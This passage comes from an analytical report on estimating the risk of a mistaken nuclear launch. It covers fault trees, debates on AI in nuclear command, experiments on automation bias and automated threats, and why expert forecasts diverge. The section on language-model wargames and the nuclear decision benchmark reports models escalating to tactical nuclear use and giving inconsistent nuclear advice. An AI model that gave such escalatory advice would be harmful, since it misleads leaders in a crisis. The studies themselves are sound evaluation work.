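Crises also create dependence. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied the American system, on how NORAD combined its evidence. It gave roughly equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so a single faulty sensor could provide the second sign. NORAD also worried that an unexplained sensor failure might be sabotage, and in a crisis it would have treated such a failure as a sign of attack.

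Under a rule that requires two signs of an attack, AI in intelligence analysis could matter as much as AI in the sensors. A mistaken AI-assisted assessment that an adversary was preparing to strike would provide one of the two signs before the sensors detected anything. Barrett and colleagues partly allow for this by giving crises their own branch. But they treat most other inputs as unrelated, and they treat the frequency of crises as fixed, although false alarms could affect it.

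### Missing routes and false precision

A fault tree can't include a failure that nobody thought of, and each route to failure it omits makes its estimate too low. Barrett and colleagues leave out unauthorized launches, deliberate attacks and every pair of countries except one, and their alarm data come from before anyone could fake a video of a leader. A tree can also overestimate the risk by leaving out safeguards, such as an officer who refuses to pass on an order. Barrett and colleagues think some of their inputs are too high, including the chance of a crisis, but that the omitted routes may still make their overall result too low.

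The estimate can also be very imprecise. In the AI example, suppose the alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1 a year, the share in a crisis from 2% to 30%, and the share not caught from 0.2% to 20%. The risk without AI then ranges from 0.0004% to 6% a year, a factor of 15,000. Quoting it as 0.06% would hide nearly all of that uncertainty.

Barrett and colleagues respond by rounding to one significant digit and asking readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. Hellman argues that even a crude estimate is useful, because a risk of 1% a year calls for a very different policy from one of 1 in 100 million. He is right about that comparison, but hardly anyone now defends 1 in 100 million. The current disagreement is between figures like 0.02% and 1%, and none of these models is precise enough to settle it.

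A better defence of a fault tree is that it can show how a change would affect the risk even when the level of risk is unknown. In the AI example, halving the number of alarms while tripling the share not caught raises the risk by 50%, whether the starting estimate is at the top or the bottom of the 15,000-fold range. The submarine result in Barrett's model is useful for a similar reason, though it depends more on assumptions about decision times.

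James Acton, a nuclear policy expert whom Persbo (2024) quotes in *Atomic Horizons*, thinks the main value of making an estimate is that writing down the sequences of events and giving each a probability lets policymakers find out which assumptions they disagree about. Two officials arguing about AI in a warning centre might discover that they both expect it to halve the false alarms and disagree only about whether the people watching the screens would still question the remaining ones.

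## What simulations and experiments show about AI in a nuclear crisis

Nobody has field data on most of AI's effects in a nuclear crisis, including how people would treat the false alarms that an AI warning system failed to remove. Analysts have argued about these effects for years, and researchers have more recently run experiments. In some, language models led invented countries through nuclear crises. In others, soldiers, legislators and ordinary citizens responded to advice or threats from machines. Forecasters can learn from this work, but they can use very few of its percentages directly.

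### The case for more AI

In January 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held a debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in its NC3 systems. Sarah Mineiro, an associate of CSIS's Aerospace Security Project, made the opening case (CSIS, *PONI Live Debate*, 2025). She would allow AI almost everywhere except in launching weapons without human supervision, though she admitted to exaggerating a little for the debate.

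Her main argument is that AI could give the president more of a missile's half-hour flight to think about what to do. Machines are good at spotting patterns and departures from them, so they could identify the missile and work out its path. She also wants AI used in modelling, wargames and exercises to prepare planners before a crisis.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that automation has already made airliners and nuclear power plants safer. They expect similar gains in nuclear operations if governments use it properly, with fewer accidents and more faithful transmission of orders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, add that AI could search a country's own command system for weaknesses. They also note that faster processing helps early warning less against an adversary with few missiles, because there is less data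 to process.

Mineiro assumes that the minutes saved in the warning centre reach the president, but they might not. If software identifies an attack four minutes sooner, the military could use those minutes to prepare more options, or ask for a decision four minutes earlier. A forecaster who accepts that AI speeds up processing still has to judge whether the president would get the extra time.

### The case against

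Paul Scharre, who opposed Mineiro, called AI "a completely unreliable technology that we do not understand". He said an AI system might be right 80% or 90% of the time, which could be good enough to help a radiologist but not to help control nuclear weapons.

Scharre also doubts that keeping a human in the loop solves the problem. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. People were nominally in charge, but they didn't understand how their highly automated system would behave in an unfamiliar situation. He expects the same trouble in nuclear command, where adversaries could make it worse by fooling the software or tampering with its training data. He thinks an AI system would also lack the background knowledge that made Petrov suspicious in 1983.

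His best argument is that AI may work well in peacetime and fail in a crisis. Machine-learning systems do badly in situations unlike their training data, and nobody has training data from a nuclear war. In the earlier example, a country has 0.3 serious false alarms a year, a tenth of them in crises. Suppose new software removes 90% of the alarms in calm periods but doubles the number in crises. The total would fall from 0.3 to 0.087 a year, and officials would reasonably call the system a success. But the alarms in crises, which are the dangerous ones, would rise from 0.03 to 0.06 a year. Even if people caught the same share of them as before, the risk of a mistaken launch would double.

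Scharre is less convincing when he compares AI with perfection, because the fair comparison is with the existing system. He takes it as a sign that the military would botch the introduction of AI that in 2007 the US Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours, during which they were flown from North Dakota to Louisiana without anyone noticing. The incident is at least as good a reason to think that people make serious mistakes without AI.

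The two debaters also disagreed less than the motion suggested. Mineiro counted the AI used to design computer chips as AI in nuclear command. Scharre thinks that use is sensible and objects mainly to AI that shapes decisions. Michael Horowitz told the Texas National Security Review, in *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), that people keep changing what they count as "artificial intelligence". Once computers could win at checkers, for example, winning no longer seemed to require AI. Two analysts can therefore disagree about the effect of "AI" and both be right, if one is picturing a well-tested signal filter and the other a chatbot.

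Scharre had taken a more balanced view in the 2019 paper, in which Horowitz and colleagues argued that the effect would depend on where a country used automation, how well it designed the system and how it trained the operators. They also expected the riskiest uses to appeal most to states that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike. If so, a forecaster can't treat the spread of AI and the quality of its use as independent, because the governments most eager to automate would also have the least patience for testing.

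*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), accepts the central claims of both sides, that AI improves strategic warning and that it adds vulnerabilities that could lead to inadvertent escalation. Both claims are probably correct, but a forecaster cannot determine from them whether AI raises or lowers the overall risk, or by how much.

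### Language models in charge of a crisis

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early result. In each simulation, one language model controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The researchers warned that their instructions had probably affected the models' behaviour, so the results shouldn't be read as a guide to how such systems would act in general.

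*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer game. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each leader assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move, then announced an intention and chose an action that didn't have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

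Both sides sent nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and threats of a strategic strike (an attack on the enemy's homeland) in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the game's accident rule raised to the maximum.

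The figure for tactical use is probably too high even as a description of the games. Payne numbered the actions by severity and counted everything from 450 upwards as tactical use. That range includes strategic threats, at 850, so a game could count as one with nuclear use even if the leaders only made threats. Claude, explaining one such threat, described it as "staying below actual nuclear use".

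The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, although nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces. A big enough lead won the game outright. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming", but this is less surprising in a game where the milder side generally lost territory. The rules don't fully explain the models' behavior, since GPT-5.2 showed restraint in the games without a deadline and lost all four of those it played against other models.

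The games also simulated accidents by giving a nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of turning into a more severe one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. That figure mostly reflects the chosen percentages and the length of the games, so it isn't evidence of how often real command systems fail.

Payne's finding about deadlines is more useful. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. Still, the result gives forecasters reason to treat a model's good behaviour in tests without time pressure as weak evidence about its advice to a president with ten minutes to decide. The 21 games are too few to measure how much time pressure matters,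 and newer models have since replaced all three that Payne used.

### The same question asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested individual decisions instead of whole games. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences about a threat to the state's survival. They gave each of the 9,514 resulting prompts to each of eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

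In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The two nuclear options together made up between 8% and 23% of a model's answers. The lowest share was from ERNIE and the highest from GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

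All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear option at least once. An official who asked such a model only once wouldn't know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows some randomness, so a military system could be made more consistent. That wouldn't necessarily make it more cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

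The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the added sentences did. Across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The added sentences raised the rate by at most about eight percentage points. The comparison between countries describes the models' answers and is not a forecast that North Korea is three times as likely to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of the difference may reflect real doctrine, and the models often reasoned from a country's stated policies.

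### From 95% to under 2%

The results of these two studies seem to conflict sharply on how readily language models use nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, which was tested in both, crossed Payne's tactical threshold in 64% of its games but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on the benchmark.

Much of the gap comes from counting games in one case and answers in the other. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players, so each contained about 31 decisions. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

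1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%

A model that looks very restrained on single questions could therefore use nuclear weapons in nearly half of long games. The remaining difference could easily come from Payne's rules, his broad definition of use, and the way a game gets worse as it goes on.

Both rates could help estimate the chance that a model gives escalatory advice if somebody consults it in a crisis. Neither is the probability that a real government would launch, which depends on further steps that have to be estimated from other evidence. Both studies used invented situations and general-purpose models that are not known to be part of any NC3 system, and neither included an officer who had to verify an order or an adviser who could object.

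Suppose a forecaster gives a serious nuclear crisis a 2% chance each year. If one occurs, she thinks there is a 10% chance that a language model's advice reaches the leader, and a 1% chance that advice to use nuclear weapons would change the leader's decision. With a 2% chance of such advice, the yearly risk by this route is:

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0000004, or 0.00004%

Using 95% instead gives 0.0019%, almost 50 times as much. These inputs are invented, but the example shows that choosing the wrong study could change the estimate more than years of political events. The estimate also depends heavily on the last step, whether a person would follow the advice, and language-model simulations leave that step out.

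### Do people trust the machine too much?

Experiments with people address that question more directly. They could help estimate one number in the earlier break-even test, the factor by which AI changes the share of false alarms that nobody catches. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can cause people to lose meaningful control of a system.

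*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in national security. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task with help from either a human or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among people who knew the most. Trust also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers described the aid as highly competent.

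If the same pattern holds in a warning centre, a short training course could be worse than none, because it might move officers from distrust to excessive trust. Whether it holds is very uncertain, because the participants were members of the public, not trained crews, and their answers had no consequences for their careers or countries. The experiment is better evidence that trust varies with knowledge than it is of how often an officer would accept a false warning.

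Soldiers may behave differently. In "Black Box Warfare", a study whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. They tended to distrust its recommendations, especially when an attack would cause a lot of collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced the distrust.

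This is reassuring about the risk that officers will obey a machine that recommends a nuclear strike, but less so about early warning, where the machine may only report that something is there. An officer who would refuse to kill on a computer's advice could still believe its radar track. Distrust can also be dangerous. If the software in 1983 had correctly identified the supposed missiles as reflected sunlight and a frightened officer had refused to believe it, the explanations that reduced distrust in the Israeli study would have made the situation safer. But if the software were wrong, the same explanations might make its mistake more persuasive.

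A closer test would show trained crews false alarms on old and new displays, under time pressure, and compare how many they passed on. The test would need to be large or deliberately hard. Suppose crews pass on 2% of false alarms with the old display and 6% with the new one. With 100 alarms on each, the expected counts would be two and six, a difference that could easily be chance. Harder alarms would produce more errors, but the percentages would no longer describe an ordinary shift. The ratio between the two displays' error rates would probably carry over to real operations better than either percentage.

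### Threatening to let a computer decide

AI could also raise the risk if a government uses it to make its threats more believable. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate would be close to suicidal, so the target may not believe the threat. A leader who hands the decision to a computer gives up the chance to back out. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

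They tested the idea on two samples of the British public and on 117 members of Parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. In one version, Vladimir Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's warning network detects that NATO has launched a missile or deployed strike aircraft. Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both.

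| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference, about 39% in both versions |
| Support for using force despite the threat | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

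The first public survey stated explicitly that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second left that sentence out, and the effect on support for using force was no longer statistically significant. The MPs were more willing to back down even though they didn't think the automated threat was more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The nine-point difference among 117 MPs amounts to about ten or eleven people, which is too few to support much confidence in either explanation.

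In their August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The first public sample supports both claims. The second clearly supports only the claim about credibility, and the MPs' results clearly support only the claim about backing down.

This experiment bears on whether a government would adopt automated launch at all. If automated threats work even slightly better, forecasters should put the probability of adoption somewhat higher than they would if they considered only the danger. The experiment almost certainly overstates the advantage, because participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its enemies of that, and they would have good reason to suspect a bluff.

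The 13-point rise in the perceived chance of a mistaken launch is the easiest result to misuse. It measures the fears of people in Britain who had read a few paragraphs about an imaginary war and had no way of knowing how often such a system would fail.

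## Why estimates differ by orders of magnitude

Nuclear weapons experts also disagree about these risks, often by a factor of a thousand or more. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment ran three workshops to measure that disagreement and look for its causes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gave experts and superforecasters four months to debate catastrophic risks, with prizes for changing each other's minds.

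### Twelve invented crises

The Carnegie workshops in Washington, London and Stanford dealt with American conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China respectively. 36 people completed the exercise. One attended two workshops and another attended all three, so there were 39 sets of answers.

Each group read four one-page crisis scenarios, along with assumptions about each side's forces and policies in 2029. The Carnegie Endowment has published all twelve scenarios. In one, the United States announces that it will build a storage site for nuclear warheads in Japan, and China later shoots down an airliner near a military exercise. In another, Kim Jong Un dies, his sister and his generals fight over the succession, and a torpedo sinks a South Korean patrol boat. In a third, North Korea shoots down a private jet taking a child to a kidney transplant and announces that it has destroyed an American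 bomber.

The only use of AI in these crises is a faked photograph of a Chinese general's arrest, and the nearest thing to a false alarm is the private jet. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often warning systems fail. It is better evidence of how much informed people disagree about what happens once a crisis has begun. Any estimate of the risk of a mistaken launch has to account for that stage too.

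Participants estimated the chance that each crisis would climb from one threshold to another:

- 0: the initial crisis
- 1: 100 additional deaths
- 2: the adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert
- 3: the adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region
- 4: the United States uses a nuclear weapon
- 5: the adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state

The experts had to give a probability for each of the five steps from one threshold to the next. They could also give probabilities for any of ten jumps that skipped thresholds, such as from the initial crisis straight to nuclear use. Any detonation outside a country's own territory counted as nuclear use, even a test in a remote place.

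### How a tenfold disagreement becomes a 100,000-fold one

Participants' estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack on a US state in one of the China crises differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Carnegie Endowment researchers illustrate the gap by imagining that the crisis happened once every second. An observer would wait an average of eleven seconds for an attack under one participant's estimate, and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe under another's. These waits correspond to probabilities of about 9% and roughly one in a billion trillion per crisis.

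Part of the spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Suppose a failure requires five steps, and one person gives each step a 10% chance while another gives each 1%. Their probabilities for the whole chain are one in 100,000 and one in 10 billion, which differ by a factor of 100,000. A threefold disagreement about each step would become a 243-fold disagreement (3⁵) about the chain. The same thing happens in a fault tree for AI failures, so a wide spread in the final estimates can come from fairly modest disagreements about the parts.

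Multiplying probabilities across steps doesn't justify the most extreme answers, though. If those two participants had considered only the step-by-step route, one would have needed to give each step about 62% on average and the other about 0.006%. The second figure is very hard to defend for a crisis in which people have already died. Carnegie's researchers accept that one in 10 billion and one in a million billion probably don't really differ, because both mean "this won't happen". They therefore left out the extremes and measured the spread from the 15th to the 85th percentile. The estimates still differed by many orders of magnitude, both for any nuclear use and for an attack on a US state. The researchers had hoped to learn whether North Korea was more dangerous than Russia, or a succession struggle more dangerous than a foreign provocation, but the uncertainty was far too large to tell.

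### Confidence about the route

In discussion, most participants stressed how hard it was to predict the course of a crisis, but their estimates implied much more confidence. There are 16 possible routes from the initial crisis to an attack on a US state, so each would have a probability of about 6% if all were equally likely. On average, each participant's favourite route had a probability of 70% to 75%. But participants disagreed about which route was most likely, with between five and eight different favourites in each crisis. In one North Korean crisis, a participant was 99.999% sure that any attack on a US state would come straight from the initial crisis, while another's estimates implied a 100% chance that the conflict would pass through every threshold on the way.

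The answer sheet probably created some of this certainty, because anyone who left all ten optional jumps blank automatically gave the step-by-step route 100%. Carnegie's researchers found no correlation between the number of jumps a participant filled in and confidence in the favourite route, but they excluded participants who had left every jump blank.

In about two-thirds of cases, participants thought a nuclear conflict was most likely to stop after the adversary's regional use and least likely to reach a US state. The researchers call this optimism about managing escalation, but it may largely reflect a definition of nuclear use that includes tests and demonstrations. Participants expected the first use to be one of these, and they doubted that the United States would respond to it with a nuclear weapon. A participant could therefore believe that a nuclear strike on an American base would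 almost always lead to all-out war and still appear optimistic in these results.

Participants agreed more about which steps mattered. The researchers calculated how far a 1% cut in each step's probability would reduce the chance of an attack on a US state. If there were only one route to an attack, a 1% cut to any step would reduce the total by 1%, but with several routes, a step matters more if more of the risk passes through it. Steps near the top of the ladder had the largest effect in all three workshops. Few participants could think of a practical way to make those steps less likely, and many suggested policies they would have recommended before the exercise, such as hotlines, which the researchers admit was disappointing.

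Preventing an early nuclear alert looked more achievable. If an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, participants' figures gave a 40% to 45% chance that it would do so before 100 more people had died. One motive they discussed was fear that the other side could destroy those forces, and a false or misleading warning could easily create that fear.

### Four months of argument

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. Participants made their own forecasts, shared them, discussed them in teams and could then revise them. Each team also wrote a summary of its main arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a launch ordered in response to a false alarm would count in its nuclear questions, but a weapon that went off by accident would not.

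| Median forecast (number of people) | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts | Experts' answer as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people by 2030 | 4% (37) | 4.5% (4) | 1.1 |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 4% (88) | 8% (13) | 2 |
| Nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.074% (88) | 0.55% (13) | 7.4 |

The two groups' medians are closest for a single explosion and furthest apart for extinction. Dividing the third row by the second gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would become an extinction, about 2% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. So on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the gap on extinction comes from disagreement about what happens after the war. Teams disagreed especially about nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow if burning cities filled the upper atmosphere with soot.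 Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause one, while others doubted that even a global war would.

The institute also concluded that superforecasters expected more nuclear proliferation but less nuclear conflict than experts did. The claim about proliferation is weak because only one nuclear expert forecast the number of warheads and only three forecast the number of nuclear-armed countries.

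Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that discussion did not materially change either side's views, despite the incentives. They think this would be puzzling if participants were patiently weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions that would not embarrass them for decades. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long run.

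The idea that distant deadlines let people indulge their biases fits the nuclear forecasts poorly. If it were right, the gap between experts and superforecasters should widen for later deadlines. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the experts' median was about double the superforecasters' for 2030, 2050 and 2100. For extinction, the gap shrank from a factor of 20 for 2030 to 7.4 for 2100. A simpler possibility is that many participants had already heard most of the arguments, so four months of discussion would have given them little reason to change their estimates.

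### Why experts give higher estimates than superforecasters

The evidence mostly does not support the explanation that experts give higher estimates because they know more about the dangers. Superforecasters did not raise their estimates when experts shared what they knew during the tournament, and years of experience made no significant difference in the 2024 survey. Expertise was also unrelated to estimates at the Carnegie workshops, though the estimates varied so widely that only a very large difference between groups would have been visible. Knowledge may still matter for mistaken launches, because the groups in the 2024 survey differed most on accidental and inadvertent detonations, where it helps to know how warning centres and weapons work.

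Worried people choosing to study nuclear weapons can't explain the gap. In the tournament, experts on other subjects gave a median probability of 8% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, the same as the nuclear experts, and people who study existential risk in general gave 7.2%. Many of these experts had chosen to study some kind of disaster, so a more general worry about disasters might still explain their estimates. But members of the public, who had not chosen to study disasters, gave 10%.

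Superforecasters are therefore the unusual group. They earned their title on short-term questions, where predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is usually right, and they may carry that habit over to questions where it doesn't work. Their record doesn't show which group is right. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and domain experts have been about equally accurate overall on the tournament's questions that have resolved so far.

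Superforecasters may also start from the absence of past catastrophes and adjust too little. Tournament participants disagreed about the historical base rate. Most put the base rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two events in 77 years, or between 1.3% and 2.6% a year. Still others excluded the Second World War as an exception, which brought the rate back to zero. Participants with higher forecasts tended to give more weight to Cold War close calls.

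If this explanation is right, the gap should be large for events that have never happened and small for events with plenty of precedents. The 2024 survey broadly shows that pattern. Experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about Iran acquiring nuclear weapons, which other countries have done before, but their estimates for mistaken detonations differed by more than a factor of ten. Deliberate detonation fits less well, because its record since 1945 is just as empty but the medians differed only by a factor of two. Even so, reliance on the empty record explains more of the results than the other candidates. It doesn't show which group is wrong, since superforecasters could be relying too much on the record, or experts too much on the close calls.

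Some of the disagreement arises because participants read the question differently. The Carnegie thresholds applied for as long as the crisis lasted, with no fixed deadline. Nuclear experts generally expected a conflict to be over quickly, and some said a one-year limit would hardly have changed their answers. Forecasters mostly expected events to move more slowly and would have given lower estimates under such a limit. One of the Russian crises begins after months of renewed war in Ukraine. If Russian and Ukrainian soldiers count towards the 100 additional deaths, the war could pass that threshold in a day, but a participant who counted only NATO's dead might think it unlikely. The 2024 question about catastrophe had a fixed date and a death toll, so different readings probably explain little of the fivefold gap in its estimates.

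Williams and colleagues found that participants' views on deterrence and escalation did not significantly predict their estimates in the 2024 survey, although beliefs about deterrence seem the most natural explanation for the differences. The result is informative because, with 110 experts, a simple correlation that explained a tenth of the variation would have had about a 90% chance of reaching statistical significance.

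The general question may have been too broad to reveal the difference. Suppose one expert thinks deterrence fails in 0.1% of years and another thinks it fails in 1%. Both would agree that deterrence works, but over 21 years the first expert's rate implies a 2% chance of at least one failure and the second's implies 19%. A survey can only detect this disagreement by asking how often deterrence fails.

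### From 5% to one in 15 million

The format of the answer can affect an estimate more than any of these beliefs. As part of the tournament project, the institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of low-probability events and then answered in the form "1 in X". The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, which is about 750,000 times smaller than 5%.

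The answer format can make estimates differ widely between two surveys even when people's views have changed much less. On a percentage scale, 1% feels like almost nothing, and anything smaller requires a decimal point. The public's answers about extinction through nuclear war suggest that many people treat 1% as the bottom of the scale. Their median was 1% for both the period to 2030 and the period to 2050, although the second is more than three times as long. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 0.001%, a thousand times lower. In the "1 in X" format, a person can go from 1 in a thousand to 1 in a million by typing three more zeros, and may choose a big number simply because the event seems very unlikely.

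The follow-up changed both the format and the examples. An example that describes a one-in-a-million event may pull answers towards that figure in any format. An experiment could separate the effects with four groups, two answering in percentages and two in "1 in X", with only one group in each pair seeing examples. Comparing the two percentage groups would show the effect of the examples alone.

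Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed than the public, because many of them have thought about these probabilities before. But a much smaller effect on them could still matter. If the percentage format only kept some experts from going below 1%, it could account for much of the twentyfold gap on accidental detonations. The Carnegie workshops may instead have pushed estimates down, because participants wrote probabilities by hand for each step, and multiplying five small probabilities can produce a number lower than any of them would have written directly.

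### Separating disagreement from noise

The spread in Carnegie's results comes partly from real disagreements about escalation, since participants gave different reasons and picked different routes. Carnegie's researchers argue that the spread is not an artifact of forecasting, but they also report that some participants didn't understand conditional probability when they arrived and some still struggled with it during the exercise. Without a separate measure of noise, nobody can say how much of the spread was disagreement.

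One measure would be to ask the same people again a few weeks later. Small probabilities vary by factors, so it makes sense to take the logarithm of each answer first. If people's views haven't changed and they don't remember their earlier answers:

noise variance = ½ × variance of (first answer − second answer)

When people answer the same question twice, the variance of the noise in a single answer is half the variance of the differences between their first and second answers, because both answers contain noise. Suppose a group's answers have a standard deviation of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so a typical answer is within a factor of ten of the middle. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.7, or a factor of five, the noise variance is 0.245. Noise is then about a quarter of the variance in the group's answers, and removing it would narrow the typical spread only from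 a factor of ten to a factor of 7.4. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2, or a factor of 16, noise is nearly three-quarters of the variance, and removing it would narrow the spread to a factor of 3.4. Nobody appears to have run this test on nuclear forecasts.

Asking the same question twice would miss some noise, because a person who writes 1% for everything very unlikely will do so both times. A survey could instead ask forecasters to compare the event's likelihood with dice rolls. The chance of rolling two sixes in a row is 2.8%, three sixes 0.46% and four sixes 0.08%. The experts' median for an inadvertent detonation before 2030, 1.3%, falls between two and three sixes, and the superforecasters' 0.1% falls between three and four. If both groups chose the same comparison, part of the gap between their estimates would come from how they write small numbers. Different choices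 would be stronger evidence that they disagree about the risk.

People in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Knowledge of nuclear warning systems can't explain why someone expects more pandemics. The pattern could come from a general belief that modern societies are fragile, or merely from a habit of using larger numbers. Either way, some of the apparent disagreement about nuclear command comes from broader differences between forecasters.

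### What to tell a president

Governments already act on probabilities of this kind. The journalist Bob Woodward, cited by the Carnegie Endowment, reported that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled his troops in Kherson. The estimate apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said that even a rise from 5% to 15% would have been extremely serious, and that such fears were one reason America was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons.

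Carnegie's researchers want decision-makers to demand a statement of uncertainty with every forecast, rather than ignore the forecasts. They suggest that the simplest such statement is the range of individual estimates behind the number. They also want leaders to ask each adviser, preferably alone, how escalation would probably happen. Two advisers might both say 10%, but better sensors would reassure only the one who fears a false warning, not the one who expects a losing army to use nuclear weapons deliberately.

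Carnegie advises forecasters to give one significant figure, or only the order of magnitude. In a newer forecast, *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Hu, Kamel and Story (2026) put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030 at 1.3%, rising to 3.4% if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and falling to 1.1% if it doesn't. If the overall figure is a weighted average of the other two, the chance of deployment must be about 9%. Rounding alone would allow anything from 4% to 13%, before counting any disagreement among the forecasters. Under Carnegie's rule, the headline figure would be "about 1%", with the range of individual forecasts beside it.

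However, rounding discards useful information. Williams and colleagues cite a 2018 study of geopolitical forecasts in which precise probabilities became less accurate when researchers replaced them with broad ranges. Rounding would also turn both 1.3% and 1.1% into 1%, hiding the small benefit of ruling out a deployment. A sensible compromise is for forecasters to record and combine their exact numbers and round only the figure they give to a president.

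## Whether forecasting skill carries over to rare events

A range of forecasts shows a president how much people disagree, but not whether any of them can estimate the chance of a mistaken nuclear launch. The main reason to trust them is their record on questions that have already resolved. Most of those questions concerned more ordinary events over shorter periods, so the case for trusting the nuclear estimates needs four premises:

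- Forecasters with good records are skilled and not just lucky.
- Their skill lasts when they forecast decades ahead.
- It holds for probabilities below 1%.
- Combining their answers cancels most of the errors that remain.

The 2024 forecasts depend to different degrees on forecasting skill carrying over to long-range questions and to rare events. The question about a catastrophe by 2045 is long-range. The question about an inadvertent detonation before 2030 covered less than six years, but the median superforecaster gave that event only a 0.1% chance.

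### Scoring small probabilities

A forecaster can be well calibrated, with probabilities that match how often events happen, and still not be very useful. Suppose ten of 100 events happen. Someone who gives each of them 10% is perfectly calibrated, but so is someone who gives 50% to a group of 20 that includes all ten, and 0% to the other 80. The average Brier score distinguishes between them because it is the sum of two parts:

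Brier score = calibration error + refinement

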